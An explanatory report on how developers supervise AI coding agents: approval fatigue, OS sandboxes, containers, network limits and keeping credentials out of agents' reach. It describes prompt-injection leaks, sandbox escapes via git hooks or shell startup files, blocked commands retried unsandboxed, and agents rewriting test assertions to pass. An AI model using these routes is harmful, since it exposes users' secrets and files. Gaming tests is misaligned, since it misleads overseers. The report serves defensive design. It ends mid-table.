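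The survey asked how often respondents approved each of seven kinds of agent action without close review. Sixty-four percent answered "often" or "very often" for at least one kind. The figures for individual kinds were lower, ranging from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Developers seem to be more careful with some of the riskier actions.

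Reviewing code carefully made little difference to how closely people checked their agents' actions. Among the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. With groups of this size, that gap could easily be chance. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, were less likely to skip close review of destructive commands, access to secrets or regulated data, and changes to production settings. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

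Developers who knew about the risks of agents were more likely to skip close review. Of the 147 who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents and how they had been recruited, but its exact size is uncertain because the second group was small.

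The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show which came first or establish that hearing about incidents makes developers careless. People who use agents for more ambitious work may hear more stories and also approve more freely, even if they don't use agents more often. Some may have stopped reading prompts because they watch the agent's output instead. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that warning developers about incidents will by itself make them read prompts more closely.

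These answers are self-reported, so they reflect only habits that respondents were willing to admit to, and each respondent decided what counted as "close review". Approving `npm test` without studying it may be sensible in a familiar project. The survey had no question about allow rules, so some people who rarely see a prompt may have answered as though they approved each action. It also didn't measure how many dangerous commands respondents let through, which Anthropic's experiment measured under less realistic conditions.

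Wu, Wermke and colleagues compared how much autonomy developers gave their agents in 11 kinds of work with the developers' approval habits for the seven kinds of action. In 48 of the 77 pairs, developers who granted more autonomy also more often approved actions without close review. The other 29 pairs showed no clear relationship. Approval prompts may therefore get the least attention from the developers whose agents do the most unsupervised work.

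### Approval fatigue and earlier research on warnings

People stopped reading prompts long before coding agents existed. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation leaves people monitoring a system they no longer operate. As Wu, Wermke and colleagues recount, she observed that the less often such a system fails, the less practice people get at catching the remaining failures. Later research found that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else, as a developer is when answering prompts while working on another task.

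Security researchers similarly found that people pay less attention to a computer warning each time they see it, an effect called habituation. In a 2015 brain-scan study, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues found that the effect is weaker when warnings change their appearance. Wang and colleagues compare approval prompts for agents to browser warnings about insecure websites, which users also learned to click past.

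Studies of permission requests on Android phones also found that people may not understand a request even when they read it. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that those requests concerned access to protected resources, whereas a coding agent chooses its commands as it works. A phone user could in principle learn once what camera access means, but a developer may face a command they have never seen before. A coding agent's prompts can be as frequent as browser warnings and harder to understand.

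*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited supply that every prompt from a coding agent depletes. It argues that asking more questions can therefore weaken the safeguard, and concludes that the safest policy is to ask about fewer actions than possible.

Anthropic's figures show how this might work, assuming that the number of prompts causes the whole decline. If a harness requires approval for every command and a dangerous one appears after more than 50 prompts, the user has about a 5% chance of stopping it. Suppose instead that a filter lets most harmless commands run without approval, so the user is still fresh when the dangerous one appears, but it also wrongly lets through one dangerous command in ten. A fresh user has a 17% chance of stopping a dangerous command that needs approval, so the overall chance is 0.9 × 17%, or about 15%. The imperfect filter triples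 the chance of stopping a dangerous command, though most dangerous commands still run.

Yan's participants didn't benefit from fewer prompts, but a session of 18 actions is probably too short to cause much fatigue. In Wauters's game, players missed fewer threats after the first few commands and then more toward the end. Wauters acknowledges that the clock may have caused the later increase, since it gave players a reason to rush the last commands.

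Approval fatigue also leads people to turn off the prompts altogether. Zhong and colleagues found automatic approval in 80 reports of file damage and attribute it to this fatigue, since users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. A study of how carefully people answer prompts leaves out these users.

### From approving to interrupting

Users who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent by watching it work and interrupting when something looks wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how supervision changes as people gain experience with Claude Code. According to *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

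Interruptions also rose with experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by the Greek Courier, reports that users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%. Anthropic attributes the increase to a change in strategy. Beginners approve each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. Resilient Cyber agrees and calls the change deliberate. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarizes the same study under a heading that says experienced users don't intervene much more often.

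Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the numbers would look similar if people had become less careful. With automatic approval, an agent can do more per turn, so there is more to interrupt. A user who approves by hand can refuse a command instead, and a refusal may not count as an interruption. Also, only heavy users reach 750 sessions, so part of the trend may reflect who keeps using the product.

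Developers interrupt agents more often to correct their work than to prevent damage. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 51% because it changed more than they had asked, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. An interruption can save the rest of a long task that has gone wrong, but it has to come before the damage is done. The script in the September deletion ran for 103 seconds, long enough for someone watching closely to stop it partway, but a command that sends a password to an outside server can finish before anyone has read it.

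## How a sandbox confines commands

The harness sets a sandbox's limits in advance, and the operating system enforces them while a command runs, whether or not anyone has noticed that the command is dangerous.

### One test run inside a sandbox

Suppose Claude Code has edited a file in `~/shop`, a project in the user's home directory, and the model writes a tool call for `npm test`. With the sandbox on, the harness builds a policy from its defaults and the user's settings. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, the default policy lets a command write to the working directory and a temporary directory, and read almost everything on the computer. Network connections must go through a separate proxy.

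The harness then starts a launcher, which sets up the limits in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts npm under those limits. To open, change or delete a file, a program has to make a system call to the kernel. The kernel now checks every such call against the policy and refuses those the policy forbids. npm starts Node.js, Node.js starts the test runner, and the test runner may start a dozen other programs. Each process inherits the limits from the one that started it.

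The tests write a coverage report to `~/shop/coverage`, which is in the workspace, so the write succeeds. One test also tries to change `~/.npmrc`, a settings file in the home directory. The kernel blocks that write, and the program receives an error such as "Operation not permitted" on macOS or "Read-only file system" on Linux. The command `npm test` gives no sign of the write, but the kernel can still block it because it checks file operations rather than command text. A Python script or a shell redirection would get the same error, so nobody has to list every way to change a file, as the author of a command filter must. A link in the workspace to a folder elsewhere doesn't get around the restriction, because the kernel checks the file the link leads to.

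Anthropic suggests testing the sandbox by asking Claude to create a file called `~/sandbox-probe`. The attempt should fail if the sandbox is working. Claude has to run the command, because commands that users type at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox.

The command that wiped a user's Mac, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, would do much less damage in the sandbox. `rm` would fail on nearly everything in the home directory, but it would still delete the project, which is usually inside that directory and which `rm` has permission to write to. Claude Code therefore also checks the text of the command. Even in the setting that lets sandboxed commands run without a prompt, `rm` commands that it recognizes as aimed at a critical path go through the normal permission rules.

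### Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp

On macOS, harnesses use Seatbelt, a part of the system that restricts a command and all its child processes to what a written profile allows. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, describes how Cursor generates this profile at run time from the project's settings, the administrator's settings and `.cursorignore`, where users list files the agent shouldn't see. Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, but Chrome and other major programs still rely on it.

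On Linux, a harness has to combine several smaller tools. Bubblewrap starts a command with its own view of the file system, and the harness chooses which folders appear there and which are read-only. Landlock is a kernel feature that lets a process restrict itself and its children to particular folders. Seccomp blocks system calls by type, but its filters can't easily check which file a call refers to, so it can't distinguish a write to the workspace from a write to the home directory. Harnesses therefore pair it with bubblewrap or Landlock.

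A command that could write to any file in the workspace could escape any of these sandboxes, because some project files control programs that run outside them. Git, for instance, runs scripts called hooks at fixed moments, such as just before a commit. If a sandboxed command could write a pre-commit hook, the user's next commit would run it with the user's full privileges. To prevent such escapes, Claude Code and Cursor block writes to Git's hooks and configuration, to the editor settings in `.vscode`, and to the files that hold their own permission settings.

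Codex and the code editor Zed go further and make the whole `.git` folder read-only, which also protects the project's history from deletion. Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot in the terminal leave most of `.git` writable, so the agent can commit its work without leaving the sandbox. But a clean-up script that went wrong inside the project could then destroy the history along with the files, as the September script did.

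### When the sandbox blocks useful work

The 41 reports in which Zhong and colleagues found a sandbox poorly suited to the work include cases where it blocked test suites, builds or a graphics processor. Anthropic's troubleshooting list gives some ordinary causes. Jest, a common JavaScript test tool, may hang because a helper program that watches files doesn't work in the sandbox. The `docker` command also fails. On Linux, a test can't connect directly to a database already running on the developer's machine, and most database clients can't reach an outside server even if the user has allowed it. Betts and colleagues also found that many commands need unexpected privileges, even for basic test or build steps.

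When a command fails in the sandbox, harnesses usually offer to run it again outside. They have to let it fail first because Docker, bubblewrap and Landlock can't pause a file access while the user decides. Zhong and colleagues explain that Docker and bubblewrap fix the set of visible folders at launch, and that a process under Landlock can add restrictions but never remove them.

In Claude Code, the model reads the error and may request a retry without the sandbox. In Manual mode, the user then sees a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". In bypass mode, the retry runs without a prompt. A saved allow rule also approves the retry, so a user who once chose "don't ask again" for `npm test` has agreed, probably without knowing it, to let a failed test run again with full access to the machine. The strict sandbox mode setting turns these retries off.

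According to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, Copilot's prompt lets the user approve one retry, keep the blocked result or, where company policy permits, disable the sandbox for the rest of the session. Disabling it stops the interruptions but also removes the limits from every later command. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers like this push users to disable the sandbox entirely.

Cursor's developers also found that agents kept retrying the same blocked command. They changed the error text to name the limit that blocked the command and sometimes recommend requesting more access. Agents then recovered much better in Cursor's internal benchmark. The change presumably also leads to more requests to leave the sandbox, each of which a person or a model must review.

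A narrow exception is usually safer than retrying the command with full access. If a build tool must write to one cache folder, the user can add that folder to the policy and keep the other limits. Excluding a whole tool from the sandbox is riskier than it looks. If a user lets `docker compose` run outside the sandbox, the agent can edit the project's compose file to change what Docker starts, and then have Docker start it with the user's full access.

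*Claude Code Sandbox* (Emanuel, 2026), a note on the developer site makandra dev, describes a similar compromise. The team's tests wouldn't run in the sandbox, so the team allowed access to all Unix sockets, the channels through which programs on one machine communicate. "We consider the risk acceptable", Emanuel writes, because otherwise Claude Code couldn't run the tests or would have to work unsandboxed more often. That is reasonable, but one of those sockets may belong to Docker, and Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket effectively gives access to the whole host. If the user's account controls Docker, the team's setting could undo the sandbox's limits on file access.

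### Defaults in late 2026

Whether a new user gets any of this protection depends on the product. The table gives the default for agents that work on the user's own machine. The dates are those of the documentation, except in the Gemini CLI row, which comes from Zhong and colleagues' September paper.

| Product | Sandbox by default | Mechanism on Linux | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | On | Bubblewrap and seccomp | May 2026 |
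| Claude Code | Off | Bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | October 2026 |
| Cursor | On for shell commands that can run in it | Landlock and seccomp | November 2026 |
| Copilot in the terminal | Off | Bubblewrap | November 2026 |
| Copilot in VS Code | Off | Bubblewrap | August 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Off | Docker | September 2026 |

OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permission mode, and that Git, package managers and test runners inherit its limits. Commands can write only to the workspace and temporary folders, and they have no network access. OpenAI's security documentation says Codex recommends starting in read-only mode if a folder isn't under version control. These defaults seem to have lasted, because VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* described the same boundaries for Codex's default preset in November.

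Cursor changed its default in the spring of 2026. *Run Modes* dates Auto-review, the mode Cursor recommends for most people, to May 29, 2026. A week earlier, Cursor had stopped offering new users the mode that asked about every action. In Auto-review, commands on the user's allowlist run immediately. Other shell commands run in the sandbox if they can work within its limits, and a model reviews the rest.

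Copilot users have to turn on the sandbox themselves. VS Code's *AI settings reference* listed the setting as "off" in August. In November, VS Code still labeled the feature as a preview on macOS and Linux and as experimental on Windows.

Claude Code and Codex have nearly opposite defaults for new users. Claude Code has a model review actions but doesn't sandbox the commands it allows, while Codex sandboxes commands and asks the user before letting one reach outside the sandbox. Claude Code users who want both protections have to run `/sandbox`. If the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, but the setting `failIfUnavailable` makes the program exit instead. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* reports that Codex version 0.150.0 made the sandbox fail closed on Linux and Windows, so that it blocks denied paths.

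### What an 84% fall in prompts measures

Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025. Its post *Beyond permission prompts* reports that in internal use the sandbox "safely reduces permission prompts by 84%", but doesn't give the number of users or sessions or explain how Anthropic made the comparison.

The figure measures how often the agent interrupted its user, not how many harmful commands ran or how many the sandbox stopped, so the post offers no evidence for the word "safely". Fewer prompts don't show that a setup is safe, since bypass mode removes nearly all prompts and provides no protection. The comparison is also out of date. In 2025, Claude Code asked before most commands, but interactive sessions now start in auto mode, where a model makes most of these decisions. Turning on the sandbox today would probably prevent far fewer prompts.

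Betts and colleagues report a smaller effect at Cursor, where sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Like the 84% figure, this measures interruptions. The smaller reduction doesn't necessarily mean that Cursor's sandbox is worse, because its agents may have rarely stopped to ask even without a sandbox, leaving fewer stops to eliminate.

With fewer prompts, the user has fewer chances to refuse a bad command inside the workspace, but the people in Anthropic's test rarely refused bad commands when they had the chance. The sandbox also blocks nearly every write outside the workspace. For a project with a good backup, that protection outweighs the lost chances to refuse, even if the 84% figure is much too high.

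### Stronger forms of isolation

A command in an operating-system sandbox still runs on the user's own kernel and can read many of the user's files. Other forms of isolation separate it further from the host, the machine everything runs on, but they take more setup, memory or time.

| Form | What separates the command from the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | A policy that the host's kernel enforces | Some tools fail |
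| Container, such as Docker | Its own files and list of processes, on the host's kernel | Someone has to build and maintain an image |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | A second kernel, running as an ordinary program, handles most system calls | Slower system calls; some programs don't work |
| MicroVM, such as Firecracker | A small virtual machine with its own kernel | Memory for another operating system |

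The differences matter most when the code is hostile. A flaw in the host's kernel may let a command break out of an operating-system sandbox or a container, since both depend on that kernel. With gVisor, far fewer of the command's requests reach the host's kernel, so an attacker has fewer ways to attack it. To escape a microVM, an attacker would have to find a flaw in the much smaller layer that runs the virtual machine. In July 2026, researchers reported weaknesses in the sandboxes of several coding agents.

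Most public reports of damage involve mistakes or overeager actions. A mistaken command isn't an attempt to exploit a kernel flaw, so in these cases it matters more which files the sandbox exposes than how strong its boundary is. For example, a microVM with the user's home directory attached protects that directory less than a plain Seatbelt profile that allows writes only to the project.

Sandboxes take less time to start than they used to. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) report that starting a fresh Docker container or restoring a microVM from a saved state takes from hundreds of milliseconds to seconds. Saving a container's files and restarting from them takes 1 to 10 seconds, and restoring a Firecracker microVM takes 120 to 700 milliseconds. In their own measurements, two sandbox platforms built on virtual machines, E2B and CubeSandbox, took 425 and 644 milliseconds to restore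 a session. More than half of that time passed after the virtual machine had resumed, while the software inside it got ready to respond. The DeltaBox system, which copies a process that is already running, took about 2 milliseconds.

Most of these times are for restoring a saved environment, so they don't show how long a first start takes. The comparison also doesn't include gVisor. Dong and colleagues were interested in automated searches that restore an environment repeatedly, so the total time lost to a half-second delay grows quickly. A developer who starts one container for a task of several minutes will hardly notice that delay.

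Cursor rejected virtual machines for its local Mac sandbox because of their start-up delay and memory use. It rejected containers because they would have limited the agent to Linux programs, which are no use to someone developing a Mac application. An operating-system sandbox avoids both problems by running the tools already on the machine.

Vendors offer the heavier forms of sandbox mainly as cloud services. In June, GitHub (2026) released a preview that lets Copilot users start an isolated, temporary Linux machine with `copilot --cloud`. GitHub charges for the computing time, memory and storage these sessions use, while the local sandbox is included in the normal subscription.

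### The life of a disposable container

A disposable container is created from an image, a stored set of files that includes the system programs, the programming language and usually the project's dependencies. Docker creates the container by placing an empty writable layer on top of the read-only image. When a command changes a file from the image, the file system copies the file into the writable layer and changes the copy. Even a command that deletes everything in the container leaves the image intact, so the next container created from it starts with the same files.

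The harness or the user then copies the repository into the container, normally with `git clone`. A clone contains only committed work, so it leaves out unfinished edits and files that Git ignores, which often include `.env` and its passwords. This makes the container safer, but tests that need those files will fail until someone supplies harmless substitutes. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex then installs dependencies in a setup phase with network access, and by default removes that access before the agent starts.

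Once the agent starts, it can edit, build and delete in the container without asking for approval. The worst it can do to the files is ruin the copy, in which case the user loses the work done so far. Cursor's cloud agents, which run on dedicated machines, never ask for approval for an action.

When the agent finishes, its changes have to leave the container in a form that somebody can inspect. They can leave as a patch, which is a text file listing the lines the agent added and removed, or as commits on a separate branch. Claude Code's web version sends all Git traffic through a proxy that can check whether the agent is pushing only to the branch chosen for the task, so a mistaken push can't overwrite the main branch.

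Finally, the harness or the user destroys the container and its writable layer. This removes half-installed packages, leftover background programs and altered system settings, along with any work that nobody exported.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines shell commands but not the built-in file tools or the helper programs that Claude Code starts. Running the whole harness inside the container confines those too, but the built-in sandbox may not work properly there. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* reports that Claude Code's sandbox runs with reduced capabilities inside a container, and that Cursor's depends on host features that a container may not provide. In such cases, OpenAI advises letting the container provide the isolation and switching off Codex's own sandbox. It warns that a malicious project can then steal anything in the container, including Codex's login credentials.

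### When the container holds the real project

Many people start containers with a command like the following one, which Cursor's documentation gives as an example for build scripts (shortened here):

`docker run --rm -v "$PWD:/work" -w /work my-image build`

The option `-v "$PWD:/work"` mounts the current directory, so `/work` in the container is the project folder on the user's disk. If the agent runs `rm -rf /work/*`, it deletes the user's files. The option `--rm` makes Docker delete the container afterwards, which doesn't restore the files because they were stored outside its writable layer. The container still protects the rest of the machine, but the project is no safer than in an operating-system sandbox that lets commands write to the workspace.

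Development containers, which editors such as VS Code use to give a team identical tools, usually mount the project this way because the user wants to see each edit immediately. To protect the files, the user can mount the project read-only by adding `:ro` after `/work` and have the agent work on a copy elsewhere in the container.

A Git worktree is a second working folder attached to the same repository. It separates code changes but not command or network access, according to VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. The agent's edits go to a different folder, but a stray command can still reach the original one, and both folders share a single history.

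A separate copy protects the user's project from the harmful version of `make clean && make`, which deletes the source code and the Git history. Claude Code's sandbox would allow the command, since the deletions stay inside the project and the sandbox has no information about what the user wanted. Codex would protect the history but not the source code. In a container with its own clone, the command would also run, but it would leave the user's project untouched. The patch would show that the source files were gone, and the user could discard it.

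### Reviewing what comes out

A container protects the user's machine from the agent's code only while that code stays inside it. If the agent has added a harmful line to the project's test script, perhaps because of a prompt injection, that line can do little in a container without secrets or network access. Once the user accepts the patch and runs `npm test` in an ordinary terminal, the same line runs with the user's full privileges. Someone therefore has to read the exported changes before anyone runs them, even just to test the patch. The user can run those tests in another disposable container.

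The review should start with files that run automatically or control what other commands do, such as test and build scripts, the Makefile, the list of dependencies and the instructions for the team's build server. Even a one-line change to the dependency list can bring in a package whose code runs during installation. VS Code advises developers to inspect changes made through terminal commands as well as those an edit tool lists. A patch made by comparing the whole copy with the original covers both, except for files Git ignores.

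A successful test run in the container proves little if the agent also rewrote the tests, so the tests need to be read too. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that made a test pass by changing its assertions, the lines that specify the correct result, instead of fixing the program.

This review takes more effort than answering a prompt, and reviewers may skim a long patch just as they might skim a long series of prompts. But they can see what the agent changed instead of guessing from a command. The agent also isn't waiting for an answer, so they can read the patch twice or pass it to a colleague. VS Code can help with the first look because it opens a folder in a restricted mode until the user marks it as trusted. This mode disables agents and the features that would run code from the project.

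## Keeping secrets and open network access out of the sandbox

Destroying a container discards the agent's changes to the files inside it, but it can't take back a password the agent has already sent to an outside server. Limits on what commands may write don't prevent such a leak, because a command can read a password without changing anything. The risk of a leak depends on which secrets the sandbox contains and which servers its commands can reach.

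### Three conditions for a leak

A secret can leak only if the agent's commands can read it, something leads the agent to read it and pass it on, and there is a route out to someone who shouldn't have it. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the leak.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example in which a user asks Codex to fix an issue on GitHub. The issue describes a faulty script and includes instructions to run it and report the output. The script posts the project's latest commit to an outside web address, so when Codex runs it, the attacker receives the commit. The leak is possible because Codex has access to the repository, follows the instructions in the issue, and has an open network connection.

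Of the conditions for a leak, the agent's reason for sending out a secret is the hardest to remove. Malicious instructions can hide in any text the agent reads, and the agent can also leak a secret by mistake. It might, for example, paste a log containing a token into a public bug report while trying to be helpful. A model reviewer can catch some of these actions, but it has to recognize each one. Keeping secrets out of the sandbox or blocking its network connections protects the user even if nobody notices the attempt.

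Some confidential material has to be in the sandbox, because the agent can't fix source code it can't read. A company that wants to keep its code private must therefore prevent it from leaving the sandbox. Blocking network access doesn't prevent every leak, since the agent can still write a password into a file that the user later publishes. Anyone reviewing a patch should also check it for secrets.

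### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Suppose a sandbox confines writes to the workspace but leaves the network open. A planted instruction gets the agent to run a command that reads a private key from `~/.ssh` and sends it to a server. The command writes nothing outside the workspace, so the sandbox doesn't block it.

Now suppose the sandbox blocks the network but lets commands write anywhere. The command can't send the key itself, but it can add a line to `~/.zshrc`, a file of commands that the shell runs outside the sandbox whenever the user opens a terminal. The next time that happens, the line sends the key. Anthropic warns of this danger for a Claude Code setting that turns off file limits but keeps network limits.

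Claude Code's default sandbox relies mainly on network limits to prevent leaks. It lets commands read most credential files and has no built-in list of secrets to protect, but its list of permitted domains starts empty. In bypass mode, sandboxed commands can connect to any host the user hasn't explicitly denied, so a user who turns on the sandbox and then chooses bypass mode to avoid the remaining prompts has hardly any protection against theft. The `strictAllowlist` setting restores the network limit for sandboxed commands, but in bypass mode the agent can still retry a blocked command outside the sandbox without a prompt, unless the user also turns on strict sandbox mode.

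### Where secrets sit on a developer's machine

| Place | What it often holds | Why the agent's commands can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Access tokens, database passwords | Programs inherit them from the shell that starts them |
| `.env` files | The project's passwords and keys | They are in the workspace |
| `~/.ssh` | Private keys for servers and Git hosts | The agent runs under the user's account |
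| Cloud configuration, such as `~/.aws/credentials` | Keys to a company's cloud account | The agent runs under the user's account |
| The agent's own login | Access to the user's Claude or OpenAI account | The harness needs it to reach the model |

Users can block these places one by one. In Claude Code, they can list files that sandboxed commands may not read and environment variables that the harness removes before each command runs. The file list applies only to shell commands, so a user who blocks `~/.ssh` there also needs a deny rule for the built-in Read tool. Codex users can block files with permission profiles, a beta feature. OpenAI's example rule denies access to every `.env` file in the workspace.

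A fresh clone leaves out files that Git ignores, but it includes any password ever committed, even if a later commit deleted it. Claude Code can upload a local repository to its cloud service instead of cloning it from GitHub. On macOS and Linux, according to Anthropic, Claude Code leaves out uncommitted changes to `.env` files and to files whose names suggest they contain keys. On native Windows, it uploads uncommitted changes to any tracked file, whatever its name.

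### Supplying secrets only during setup

In Codex cloud, the setup phase that installs a project's dependencies can use secrets the user has configured, such as a token for a private package registry. Codex removes the secrets before it starts the agent, so an agent that follows a planted instruction won't find the token in its environment.

Codex keeps a token from the agent only if the user enters it as a secret. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, only the setup scripts receive secrets, while environment variables last for the whole task. Even then, a setup script can write the token to a configuration file. Removing the token from the environment presumably doesn't delete that file, and Codex may reuse the container's saved state for up to 12 hours.

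This design works for downloads that can finish before the agent starts, but not if the agent later finds that it needs another private package. For such cases, GitHub lets users pass secrets to Copilot's cloud agent so that it can reach an internal package registry while it builds and tests the code. The agent can then complete more tasks, but an agent hijacked by planted instructions may find secrets worth stealing.

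### Holding the credential in a proxy

A proxy is a program that passes network requests on to their destination. If it runs outside the sandbox, it can add a password or token to a request after it leaves the sandbox, so the agent can use the credential without having access to it.

Claude Code on the web keeps the user's GitHub token outside the agent's virtual machine, so a hijacked agent won't find it even by searching the whole machine. The Git program in the machine holds a substitute credential that works only with the proxy. When the agent pushes a commit, the proxy checks the substitute and replaces it with the real token.

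The proxy also restricts what the agent can do with the token, though less than it once did. When Anthropic introduced the service in October 2025, it said the proxy let the agent push only to the branch configured for the task. According to Anthropic's newer documentation, the proxy rejects branch deletions but doesn't limit which branches a push can update. A mistaken push can therefore reach the main branch unless the repository's owner has protected it on GitHub.

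Users of Claude Code on the web can protect other keys in a similar way by saving them as "network secrets" and listing the hosts that should receive them. The proxy then adds each key to requests for its hosts. Ordinary environment variables lack this protection because any command can read them. Saving a network secret also allows connections to its hosts, even if the environment's network setting would otherwise block them.

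On the user's own machine, Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder for a credential and have its proxy insert the real one into outgoing requests. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, which requires an experimental setting. Unless the user names the hosts that may receive the credential, the proxy inserts it into requests to every permitted domain, and a hijacked agent could get the proxy to send it to a site where an attacker can read it.

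A server can also send a key back, for example in an error message that repeats the request. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy that inserts a user-defined secret into a request, then searches the response for the secret, including several encoded forms, and masks any match. Docker warns that the proxy can't recognize every form, such as a key that the server splits across two fields.

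### Tokens limited to one task

When a credential has to be inside the sandbox, the remaining option is to limit what it can do and how long it works, so that an attacker gains little by stealing it. For example, a token that can only read one repository for an hour exposes little beyond the copy of that repository already in the sandbox. A hijacked agent can still misuse the token before it expires.

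OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, a guide for developers who build their own agent services, describes a limited key that connects a sandbox to OpenAI. Code written by the agent can read this key, but the key authorizes only that connection. The developer's main key, which can do much more, stays outside the sandbox.

The guide also notes that a secrets manager, a service that stores passwords in encrypted form, does not always keep them from the agent, though people often assume it does. If the service passes a password to the sandbox as an environment variable, the agent's code can read it there.

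### The agent's own login

A container with no project secrets may still contain the credentials the agent uses to reach its model. A malicious project could steal them, so OpenAI recommends turning off Codex's own sandbox in a development container only when the repository is trusted. OpenAI's example container keeps Codex's configuration between sessions, which is convenient but means a new container may start with configuration from an earlier one.

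Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for running agents, avoids the problem for agents that support sign-in on the host. The user logs in outside the sandbox, the login token stays there, and a proxy adds it to requests to the model. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* that it keeps its employees' Codex logins in the operating system's password store. A login there is harder to steal than one in an ordinary file, but how much harder depends on which programs are allowed to read it.

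### Controlling the network

Blocking all connections is the simplest rule, and Codex uses it by default on the user's machine and in the cloud. But many tasks need at least a package download, so harnesses usually let users allow specific domains.

In Claude Code's local sandbox, commands reach the network through a proxy that checks each requested host name against the permitted domains. A program that tries to connect without the proxy fails. The proxy also blocks host names that resolve only to certain local addresses. One of these is the address where cloud providers serve information to their virtual machines, often including temporary credentials.

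In Manual mode, a command that requests access to a new domain pauses until the user decides whether to allow it. The user can allow the domain for the current session or save the permission for later sessions. In auto mode, the agent lists the hosts it needs along with the command, and the model reviewer assesses both. Approval gives only that command access to those hosts, which is safer than a saved permission because later commands can't use the same access.

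Users could easily misread Codex's network access setting for the local sandbox. Turning it on gives commands unrestricted access. To apply a list of domains, users also have to turn on the `network_proxy` feature, which was off by default in May 2026.

OpenAI doesn't give its employees' agents open-ended network access. It permits expected destinations, requires approval for unfamiliar ones and blocks some, such as pastebin.com, where anyone can post text. Copilot's cloud agent also has a list of permitted hosts by default, which GitHub presents as a way to manage the risk of leaks.

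### Permitted domains that accept uploads

A list of permitted domains controls which service a command contacts, but usually not whose account on that service receives the data. Large code-hosting and storage services have millions of customers under the same few domains, so an agent that is allowed to upload to such a service may be able to upload to an attacker's account there. The proxy lets the connection through because the host name is permitted, and it normally can't read what the command sends because the connection is encrypted.

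The standard lists include many such services. OpenAI's preset for common dependencies contains github.com and azure.com. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* listed all of amazonaws.com and Google's storage service among the domains sessions could reach by default. Developers need these sites to download packages and tools, so removing them would break many builds.

Codex cloud can restrict requests to the methods that normally fetch data. This blocks ordinary uploads, but the address of a request can still carry a short piece of text, such as a password. A company can get better protection by allowing connections only to its own package server, which fetches approved packages from outside.

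The list doesn't cover all traffic. In Claude Code's local sandbox, it doesn't limit the built-in tool for fetching web pages. In the cloud version, the agent can still reach Anthropic's servers when the user has disabled network access, and Anthropic acknowledges that data may leave that way.

Anthropic has become more cautious about what its sandbox can guarantee. In October 2025 it wrote that with sandboxing "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". It now says in its documentation that the sandbox reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary, and that allowing domains such as github.com can create a path for leaks. The later description is more accurate. Allowing only a short list of domains makes theft harder, but a user who has to include a large public service should assume that a hijacked agent could send out any secret it can read.

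### A database password for integration tests

Suppose the project in `~/shop` has integration tests, which run the program with a real database. The tests read the database's address, user name and password from the environment variable `DATABASE_URL`.

Most database drivers can't connect from inside Claude Code's local sandbox. Copying the production password into `.env` is the quickest way to set up tests on real data, but those tests would fail in the sandbox. Anthropic suggests running the one script that needs the database outside the sandbox, with a prompt each time. If that script is in the workspace, the agent can edit it, so the user would have to reread it at every prompt.

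With the production database password, a hijacked agent could copy every customer record the account can read, and change or delete records if the account allows it. It could also send the password to the attacker, who could then use it from anywhere the database accepts connections until someone changed it. Even an agent that nobody has hijacked could erase production data by running the tests, because many test suites empty the database's tables before they start.

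A separate test database avoids nearly all of this. Claude Code's cloud machines come with PostgreSQL, a database program, so the agent can start it, create the tables and run the tests against `localhost`, the machine itself. In the local sandbox on Linux, a command can reach a server it started, so one script can start the database and run the tests. The password can be `test`, since it doesn't give access to anything else.

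Most of the difficulty is in the data. Someone has to write sample records and update them when the tables change, and the tests may still miss a fault that appears only with ten million orders or a customer whose name contains an unexpected character. Loading a copy of the production data could solve this, but the sandbox would then contain secret records, and using a harmless password would no longer be enough to keep secrets out of it.

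The third possibility is a broker, a service outside the sandbox that holds the password and makes the connection. Anthropic's secure deployment guidance describes this arrangement for databases and internal services. The agent calls a tool, the broker runs the query, and only the result enters the sandbox. A proxy that adds keys to web requests usually can't replace the broker, because database drivers use a different protocol. Someone therefore has to write and maintain the broker, and tests that expect an ordinary database connection may need changes.

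A hijacked agent can't steal the password from a broker, but it can send any query the broker accepts. If the broker accepts everything, the agent can still read the whole customer table and pass it on. A broker that runs five fixed queries under a read-only account exposes far less but is less useful for tests that need to create and delete records.

| Access to the database | Cost | What a hijacked agent could do | What an attacker could do later |
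|---|---|---|---|
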